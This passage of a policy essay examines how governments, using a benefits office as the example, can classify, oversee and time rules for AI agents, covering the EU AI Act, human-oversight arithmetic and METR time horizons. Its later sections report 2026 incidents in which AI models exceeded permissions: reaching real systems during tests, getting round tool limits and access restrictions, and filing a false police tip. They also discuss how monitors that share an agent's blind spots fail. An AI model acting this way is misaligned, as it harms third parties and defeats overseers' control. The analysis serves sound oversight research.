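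*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, which covers the benefits office's program. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this approach as rooted in an "abstract risk assessment", meaning that the legislator and the Commission decided in advance which kinds of system were risky. Each system's obligations then scale with its intended purpose.

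Regulating AI by use has advantages. Face-matching software can unlock a phone or pick a protester out of a crowd, and imposing the same duties on both uses would make little sense. A list of regulated uses also lets a company see which duties it would face before it spends money on development.

The original logic did not work for a model with no particular purpose. A language model can write a poem, mark an exam and assess a housing claim. If its developer declares no purpose, the law has nothing to classify, but if the law counts every possible purpose, the model is high-risk in nearly every area. Most duties would then fall on any company that built a product with the model, even though it had not trained the model and might know little about its weaknesses.

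Negotiations on the EU AI Act were still going on when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the Parliament and member states added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks. These duties depend on what a model can do and how widely people use it, while the Act's rules for AI systems depend on what the system is for.

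The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer on the Act's help site, says the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission decides whether the model poses systemic risk. An agent in a high-risk use will have to meet the high-risk requirements, which start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on how the use is classified as high-risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited tenders for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

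More detail is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission published the draft in May, it is not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026. Several points in it matter for agents:

- A general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports. Freshfields adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough.
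- Human involvement does not change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, because it does not change what the system is for.
- Several agents that work towards one high-risk decision count as one system, so a supplier can't avoid the duties by dividing the work between them.

The point about general-purpose systems is a clever fix. A supplier that doesn't state a purpose now has to answer for the dangerous purposes too, which gives it a reason to be specific. The point about teams would help with the missing £600, because someone would have to assess the three agents together.

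This fix works less well when a customer changes a system's purpose after buying it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer whose change makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the benefits office bought a general assistant whose supplier had properly excluded its use for benefit decisions, and then used it to decide claims, the office would become the provider. It would have to document, test and manage the risks of a system built on a model it did not train, which it might be badly placed to do.

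*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", because agents find new and unprogrammed ways to reach an objective. This criticism conflates a system's purpose with its methods. An agent deployed to clear the backlog of standard claims has the same purpose whether it writes to the landlord or searches the tax database. Unpredictable methods make it much harder to test the agent and foresee how people might misuse it, but they don't necessarily make it harder to classify.

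*Mind The Gap* also gives a stronger example, in which a deployer takes a freely downloadable model, puts it in a loop so that it can work through many steps, and connects it to a live database. The paper argues that this changes the system's agency so much that the distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds. Article 25 covers the change if the deployer has also moved the system into a high-risk use, but it may not if only the autonomy changes. Suppose the housing office has an assistant that suggests dates for repairs, which is not a use on the high-risk list. The office then lets it hire contractors, unlock tenants' homes through smart locks and spend up to £5,000 per job. The system probably stays off the list because its purpose is still to arrange repairs. It could therefore carry far lighter duties than a program that only advises on benefit claims.

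Autonomy does sometimes affect a system's classification under the Act, but only if the system is already in a listed area. The provider can then show that the system is not high-risk because, for example, it has the tool-like role of performing only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A program that sorts scanned payslips by date might qualify, but probably would not if it could also stop payments.

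This part of the Act largely does not cover the claimant's agent. The entry on public benefits covers systems used by authorities or on their behalf, and the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that providers intend to interact with people, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that the final guidance has wording specifically on agents. However, an agent that fills in a web form may not be interacting with a person in any obvious sense. The developer of the underlying model may have duties, but they do not cover how a benefits office should handle 300 appeals.

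### The argument that people will choose to stay in control

Perhaps these legal gaps would matter less if organisations simply kept AI on a short lead. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that they can, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They do not argue that AI will be unable to act by itself, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing. Their argument about control runs roughly as follows:

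1. Capability is different from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system can be harmless if it can't acquire much power.
2. People who use AI will not fall far behind AI acting alone, except in a few activities such as chess, where speed of calculation is decisive.
3. People can control a system without approving everything it does. They can audit it, monitor it, limit its access, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs.
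4. Organisations will have good reasons to do so. Badly controlled AI makes too many costly errors, a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, and regulators can step in where markets fail.
5. People can therefore keep AI under control through decisions about deployment, even if nobody finds a way to guarantee that a model's goals match their own.

The distinction between capability and power is useful and applies well to the benefits office. However capable an agent is, it can't order payments without access to the payments system, provided the access controls hold. The incidents of 2026 put that in some doubt. But the office controls only its own systems. It can't deny a claimant's agent the power to file a claim, because that power belongs to the claimant. Narayanan and Kapoor write as though the people who choose how to deploy AI are the people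 who have to live with it, but here the office has to live with agents that claimants chose to deploy.

The premise that assisted people will keep up with AI looks weaker than it did in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, objected that there is no reason to think the best humans are at the limit of what is possible. In July 2026 Narayanan still thought that AI lagged well behind people in creativity, with a few possible counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. By December there were more possible counterexamples, and they were much harder to call narrow. For a public office, the premise is the more modest one that a caseworker with a good AI assistant can still tell whether another AI has decided a claim correctly.

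Hardly anyone disputes that the controls Narayanan and Kapoor list are worth having. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of safety but thinks it suits an early period, when AI is close to human ability. It compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A company defending itself against hackers can assume that its spam filter isn't plotting against it, but an intelligence service has to consider whether its own staff work for the enemy. If AI systems became highly capable and had goals of their own, a government would be in the intelligence service's position. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this danger as speculative, and deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs but accepts that the pair's policy conclusions may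 be right for other reasons.

Competition is a more immediate problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise and Uber's unit failed, and they think safety was part of the reason. But they also note that social media companies competed with ever more aggressive recommendation systems, and market forces did not stop them, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular feed.

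A benefits office looks more like social media in this respect. Everyone can see a crashed car, but a claimant whom an AI agent wrongly refuses may never learn that the refusal was wrong, and can't go to another benefits office. Long waiting times are easy to measure and embarrassing for ministers, so the office has a strong incentive to delegate. It has little incentive to find its own mistakes unless a court, an auditor or a regulator applies the pressure that would come from customers elsewhere.

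Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They say that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the arrangement will either turn into rubber-stamping or be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They propose better kinds of control, but those also take time and money, and a competitor can skip them too. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so it can't support the White House's plan to automate defence workflows. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, the approach on which their policy advice depends.

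The British scenarios for 2030 support both sides. The Government Office for Science describes two futures in which AI progress continues at its recent pace, one where people remain in the loop for most tasks and one where they are pushed out of it. Capability follows the same path in both, so much depends on how people deploy AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But the officials expect commercial and security pressures to drive rapid, extensive adoption in most of their futures, and those pressures can prevent any single office from controlling how AI is deployed.

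### When nobody decides to deploy an agent

The argument about deployment also depends on somebody deciding to deploy an agent, and with general-purpose software there may be no such decision. The office buys a drafting assistant in 2026. The next year the supplier adds a feature for sending emails, and a team leader switches it on because it saves copying and pasting. Someone else connects the calendar, and then the case records, so that the assistant can fill in names and dates. By 2028 it can write to a landlord, read the answer and update a claim, and the office has an agent that no procurement panel considered. A rule that software gets only the access it needs would help a lot, but only if someone reviews all the permissions together.

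A good rule of thumb for such a review, from Narayanan's keynote, is that for now an agent should have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running automatically. The office could use a general assistant on difficult claims if a caseworker decides them. It could automate payments with a program built for that one job, or let a general agent book meeting rooms by itself. Once the drafting assistant can update claims by itself, it has all three properties, and the office should remove one.

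Organisations don't always follow this rule about what works. Narayanan said that many companies had rushed to automate processes with agents and were now recognising the limits, the costs and even the legal liabilities. That is some evidence that organisations learn, but also that they deploy first and learn afterwards. In a benefits office, the mistakes made in the meantime would harm claimants.

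Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". A government can adopt the prescription, by limiting what agents may do and paying for audits, without relying on the prediction that organisations will mostly choose well. In a September 2025 footnote, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. Narayanan expressed a similar reservation in July 2026. A strategy that relies on their thesis should include these reservations.

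### Why a good record may not carry over

Research on how people work with machines has also assumed that AI is a tool. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that for decades the field took AI systems to be "task-specific, bounded in their uncertainty, and subordinate to direct human oversight". They argue that agents break this assumption in three ways. An agent's course of action emerges while it works, so nobody can fully specify it beforehand. Its explanations may be fluent without being well founded. The agent can also change between uses, as developers update the model, users connect new tools or its memory fills up.

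Each of these undermines a different part of the tool assumption. If the agent's course of action emerges as it works, people no longer choose each step. If its explanations sound right regardless of the evidence, the accountable user has less information to judge by. If the agent changes between uses, an assessment of its purpose and abilities goes out of date. The paper is a commentary that sets out a research agenda, so it gives reasons to expect these problems but does not measure how often they occur. Some of the problems are familiar from managing people, who improvise, bluff and change their minds. Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and institutional responsibility constrain human colleagues but do not constrain an agent in the same way.

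Changes to AI systems complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that systems will earn trust by performing well on less important work. A caseworker who has handled small claims well for two years is a reasonable choice for large ones. But an agent that handled 10,000 small claims well in the spring may have a different model, a longer memory and access to another database by the autumn, in which case the spring results describe a system the office no longer has. The office could approve only a particular version and set of permissions, and repeat the tests after any change before letting the agent keep its powers. Its contract would have to require the supplier to announce every update in advance.

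## The assumption that people will supervise AI systems

An office that repeats its tests after every update still has to catch the mistakes its agent makes between tests. Most strategies give that job to people. This relies on the capability assumption that AI systems will stay slow enough and easy enough to follow for a person to notice a mistake before it does harm.

### The four conditions

Oversight is effective if a person can, in practice, stop a wrong output or action from doing harm. The supervisor needs four things:

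1. *Understanding*: they can tell whether the output is right.
2. *Time*: they have long enough to check it.
3. *Authority*: they can stop it or reverse it.
4. *A reason to disagree*: catching an error helps them, or at least costs them nothing.

The fourth condition gets the least attention. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write half a page to overrule it, and the manager tracks how many claims are closed. The caseworker would be responsible for wrongly overruling the system, but could blame the software for bad advice they accepted. Even with good training and plenty of time, most people in that job would usually click "accept".

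Agents make the first condition harder to meet. Lou and colleagues draw on a theory of teamwork that divides awareness of a situation into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. A caseworker checking a suggested refusal can mostly manage with the first two, but one watching an agent halfway through a claim also needs the third. For example, the agent's letter asking a landlord for a tenancy agreement may look reasonable, but the caseworker may not realise that the agent will close the claim if no answer comes within 14 days. Lou and colleagues warn that a person can share an agent's understanding of the current situation and still lose real oversight of where the work is going.

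### Four arrangements with the same name

Governments use "human oversight" to describe arrangements that have little in common. Under *approval of each action*, the agent waits until a person agrees. Under *sampling*, a person checks some of the actions, usually after they have taken effect. Under *monitoring with power to intervene*, the agent acts without waiting while a person or another program watches and can stop it. Under *nominal sign-off*, a person's name goes on the result, but that person lacks at least one of the four conditions.

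Approval can stop any error, but it uses the most staff time. Sampling takes little staff time and can reveal a pattern that no single file shows, such as a system that refuses more women than men, but it usually comes too late to help the claimant whose file is checked. Monitoring works only if staff are alerted before the harm occurs, so it suits a slow database update better than an instant payment.

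Sign-off is rarely meant to be nominal, but it tends to become so when the number of actions grows and the number of staff doesn't. A caseworker who clicks "confirm" 300 times in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each action, even without a break.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to providers of high-risk systems, who must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it,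 with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Once the high-risk rules start to apply, these articles will together, at least on paper, do well at giving overseers authority over the AI system and fairly well at ensuring they understand it. They set no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of cases for an overseer, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. They also give overseers little reason to disagree with the system, since knowing about automation bias does not much offset pressure from a manager who counts closed claims.

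Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A department fills out a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Training requirements also get stricter as the level rises. If the questionnaire put a housing-benefit system at level II, the department could lawfully have no caseworker in the process, but at level III a caseworker would have to make the final decision on every claim. The directive does not specify how long the caseworker should spend on each claim, so a department could meet the rule on final decisions by having someone confirm 300 claims a day.

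The American rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to housing. Agencies must train the people who operate these systems to interpret the output and act on it. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and intervention and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Because the oversight need only be "suitable", each agency can choose between approval, sampling and monitoring. This flexibility is sensible for a government with thousands of different systems, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that an agency chose badly.

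| Rule | Understanding | Time | Authority | Reason to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, through design and training | Only if "support" includes it | Yes | Only a warning about automation bias |
| Canada's directive | Partly, through training | No | At levels III and IV | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Partly, through training | No | Yes, but the agency chooses the form | No |

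None of the three firmly secures time, the condition that a more productive AI system is most likely to remove. All three governments provide a partial substitute for the fourth condition by giving people affected by some decisions a right to an explanation, an appeal or another remedy. A claimant has a strong reason to challenge a wrongful refusal, but little reason to appeal against an overpayment, and can't contest an error they never hear about.

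### What reviewers can catch

The benefits office bought its agents to save caseworkers' time. Suppose the agents take 2,000 actions a day and a caseworker needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 staff hours a day, which is the full working day of more than 13 of the office's 40 caseworkers.

Suppose that 0.5% of the actions are wrong, which makes ten errors a day, and that a caseworker who looks at a wrong action recognises it 80% of the time. The office checks a random 5%, or 100 actions, which takes five hours. On average, the sample contains half an error. Caseworkers spot 80% of that, so they catch 0.4 errors a day and the other 9.6 go through.

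Random sampling catches no more errors per hour than checking everything. Full review catches eight errors in 100 hours and the sample catches 0.4 in five hours, which is 0.08 an hour in both cases. Reviewing the sample is also dull, because if errors occur independently, reviewers will find none on about two days in three. People who keep finding nothing tend to stop looking carefully.

Checking the sample is much more useful for measuring the agents' error rate than for correcting their errors. In a month of 20 working days, caseworkers check 2,000 actions and can expect to find about eight errors. If they found 16 the next month, the manager would have good reason to suspect that the agents had got worse. But if bored reviewers started to recognise only 40% of errors, they would find about four, and the agents would seem to have improved. The office can check whether reviewers are missing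 more errors by planting known errors and counting how many they find.

The calculation can also test a strategy that expects AI use to grow. If the agents took 20,000 actions a day at the same error rate, they would make 100 errors, and five hours of random checking would still catch only 0.4 of them on average. To keep checking 5% of actions, the office would need 50 hours of checking a day, and it would still miss 96% of the errors.

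### When a monitor chooses the sample

An automated monitor could read all 2,000 actions and pass the 100 most suspicious to the caseworkers. How much this helps depends on how many of the ten errors are among those 100.

| Arrangement | Actions checked | Staff hours | Errors caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,000 | 100 | 8 |
| Random sample | 100 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Monitor whose selection includes 7 errors | 100 | 5 | 5.6 |
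| Monitor whose selection includes no errors | 100 | 5 | 0 |

A good monitor makes the same five hours of review 14 times as productive. It could also hold the 100 actions until a caseworker has read them, so that any errors the caseworker catches never reach a claimant. The other 1,900 would go ahead without delay. This is the best practical argument for keeping people involved when there is far too much for them to read.

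The last row of the table could happen if the monitor and the agents shared a weakness. Suppose the agents mistake a weekly rent for a monthly one, and the monitor, built on the same underlying model, makes the same mistake. It would rank those claims as normal and no caseworker would see them, though a random sample would eventually include one. The monitor's failure would be hard to notice because the caseworkers would still have 100 suspicious-looking files to read every day.

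The office could protect itself by reserving 20 of the 100 checks for randomly chosen actions, but it would then take five months, instead of one, to check 2,000 random actions and measure the error rate equally reliably. The office also shouldn't assume that reviewers will still recognise 80% of errors. They might look harder at a file the monitor has flagged, but 93 of the 100 flagged files would be false alarms even in the good case, and people learn to dismiss alarms that are usually false.

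### What happens when people oversee real systems

The 80% in the example may be too high. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Green also argued that the policies did harm, because the promise of a human check made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame. Green proposed instead that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before using a tool. The policies predate the spread of language models, and Green drew on research about systems that advise people, such as risk scores for judges. Supervising an agent differs from supervising those systems, but few of the differences make it easier.

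The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested human oversight by asking about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system (Gaudeul and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Some were advised by a generic system that discriminated, and others by a system programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still affected them.

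A likely reason is that discrimination shows up in the pattern across many decisions, while an overseer sees one candidate at a time. Giving overseers more time per file would not help much, but auditing 1,000 decisions might. The Centre also interviewed participants and found that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They had the authority to override the system but little guidance on when to do so. No real jobs or loans depended on these experimental decisions, so real overseers might take more care, though they might also be more tired.

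Evidence on agents comes mainly from the companies that sell them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the American developer Anthropic analysed how people use its Claude models, including Claude Code, an agent that writes software. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to have everything approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

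Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. The data don't measure how many errors either group missed.

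The company also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, even though mistakes are usually harder to see in complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the company used Claude to classify the actions and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The company also could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

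Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can test the result and undo it. But much of what the benefits office's agents do is send letters and order payments. Checking a housing decision can also take as much expertise as making it, and no automated test will show that the decision was wrong. The study shows that people relax approval as they gain confidence, but it gives less reason to expect that caseworkers could replace approval with something equally good.

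### What developers disclosed in 2026

Several developers reported during 2026 that their models had acted on real systems without permission, mostly during tests. In the four most serious cases that Anthropic disclosed, models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

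Reading the output more carefully would not have helped the people in charge meet the first condition, because they were wrong about what the system could reach. A log entry that shows a model breaking into a server looks like success to people who believe the server isn't real. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether people could supervise a system that was trying to hide something.

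Finding the incidents was a supervision problem too. Anthropic first relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for outside evaluators, along with a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

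Even at three minutes per flagged transcript, human review in the second stage would have taken 460,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people, so automated review was the only realistic option. That review used Claude to look for misbehaviour by Claude, so any blind spot the models share would have affected the result. The search found that incidents of this severity were very rare in the company's records, but it can't show how often agents would exceed their instructions in a government office, where the tasks, safeguards and access would be different.

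In a separate case, the British government's AI Security Institute challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A faulty connection can't explain this case, because specialists had chosen to give the model that access. They had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by publicly released models, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. The result still shows that expert supervisors can misjudge how far a model will go with the access they give it.

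The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less serious but closer to everyday office work. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had told each agency involved and briefed the White House.

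In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

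The police learned of the tip only when the company told them in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". The spam label, not the developer's own supervision, stopped the harm. Detectives might have spent days on a more convincing tip before anyone at the company read the transcript.

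The tip also shows the problem with limiting an agent by listing what it must not do. The instructions covered passwords and purchases but not an ordinary web form. According to Fortune, the company called most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. An agent that does this will find gaps in a list of prohibitions much faster than an official can fill them.

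OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September. A government cannot tell from such disclosures which developer's models are safest, because they depend on how hard each company looks and how much it chooses to publish. A developer with no reported incidents may have looked less carefully.

### Moving oversight from actions to systems

These failures do not make a good case for having a person approve every action. There are too many actions to review, and a tired reviewer could easily have approved the wrong one. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of each action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter approval rules, but the number of actions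 reviewers would have to check supports much of its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not sell agents, make a similar case for audits, limited access and automatic cut-offs.

Under this approach, people decide in advance what an agent may access, software monitors its actions, and auditors later examine the results in bulk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such control, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier has time to check each action, can stop it, and has no quota of claims to close. However, it may fail to recognise a harmful action, and the person who receives the alert still needs to understand it.

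Technical limits, such as a cap on the payments an agent can order, work even when monitoring misses a problem. They also don't depend on the agent obeying, as an instruction not to make large payments does. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had set a limit of this kind by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". A benefits office could likewise widen an agent's access only after testing the monitoring with planted errors and finding that it works. But a tightly limited agent does less, so an office with a backlog will be tempted to widen access before testing the monitoring.

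It is hard for outsiders to judge how well a developer's own monitoring works. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. The three reviewers work for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

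Jurkovic and colleagues based their view of the company's monitoring partly on examples that the company had left out of the published report. These examples led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry that read only the public version would therefore probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though the reviewers say it removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. The review covers only one developer, and others may monitor their models better or worse.

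The review's explanation for the low risk is its most awkward point for a government. If the models were safe in July 2026 mainly because they were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, they will become less safe as they improve, unless monitoring improves at least as quickly. A five-year strategy that relies on supervision therefore also depends on an assumption about how fast AI will progress.

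## The assumption that progress will be gradual

Few strategies include an estimate of how fast AI will improve, but every timetable implies a pace. A ministry that approves a plan for 2026 to 2031 expects its measures to suit the AI of 2031. If it schedules a review for 2028, it assumes that nothing will force a major change sooner. If it writes a rule in 2026 that starts in 2028, it expects the problem to be much the same when the rule takes effect.

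For policy purposes, progress is *gradual* if a government can notice a change, agree on a response and put it into effect before the existing measure stops working. This depends on the government as much as on AI. A council that can switch off a program in an afternoon can cope with very rapid progress, while even slow progress may be difficult for a parliament that needs four years to amend a law. Smooth progress can also be too fast to count as gradual. A quantity that doubles every four months grows without jumps, but after three years it is 512 times as large.

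### Policy lead times

Suppose that in March 2027 a new AI system makes it easy to fake a complete housing claim. The benefits office reviews its plan every January, so managers discuss the problem in January 2028. They take six months to choose a better check and a year to buy and install it. The check starts in July 2029, 28 months after the fraud became possible, even though no step was slow by the usual standards of public administration.

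Laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 and set August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already need safety checks. December 2027 is 80 months after the proposal.

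In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

Lead times let companies work out what a rule requires and let regulators hire people who can enforce it, but AI keeps improving in the meantime. If a measure of AI ability doubles at regular intervals, it grows over any delay by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time), so planners need an estimate of the doubling time.

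### How METR measures the time horizon

The usual source for that estimate is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, the average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. For the rest, METR relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
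2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR scores the results automatically, and people check runs in which the agent may have cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, so the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a three-hour one.

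A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the agent may be much more reliable on some than on others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

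METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026, using a set of tasks that includes longer and more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best public models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a time horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

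### Three years of doubling

The natural starting point for a strategy that began in February 2026 is the 12-hour horizon that the Government Office for Science gives for that month. The table shows how much that horizon would grow over several policy intervals at three rates.

| Interval | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | 2 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
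| The EU's postponement for listed uses (16 months) | 2.5 times | 4.9 times | 22 times |
| Start of most SAFE AI Act measures (18 months) | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| Three-year strategy | 8 times | 35 times | 1,024 times |
| Horizon in February 2029 | 96 hours | About 420 hours | About 12,300 hours |

The three results in the last row are roughly two and a half working weeks, ten and a half working weeks and six working years. Growth could also fall outside the range of rates in the table. It could slow to less than one doubling a year, or the doubling time could keep shrinking if AI speeds up its own development.

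The British scenarios document quotes a doubling time of seven months, but its own figures imply a much faster rate. It says the horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or seven and a half doublings at about three months each. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only 39 minutes. Extending the three-month rate to February 2029 gives about 40,000 hours, compared with 420 at the seven-month rate.

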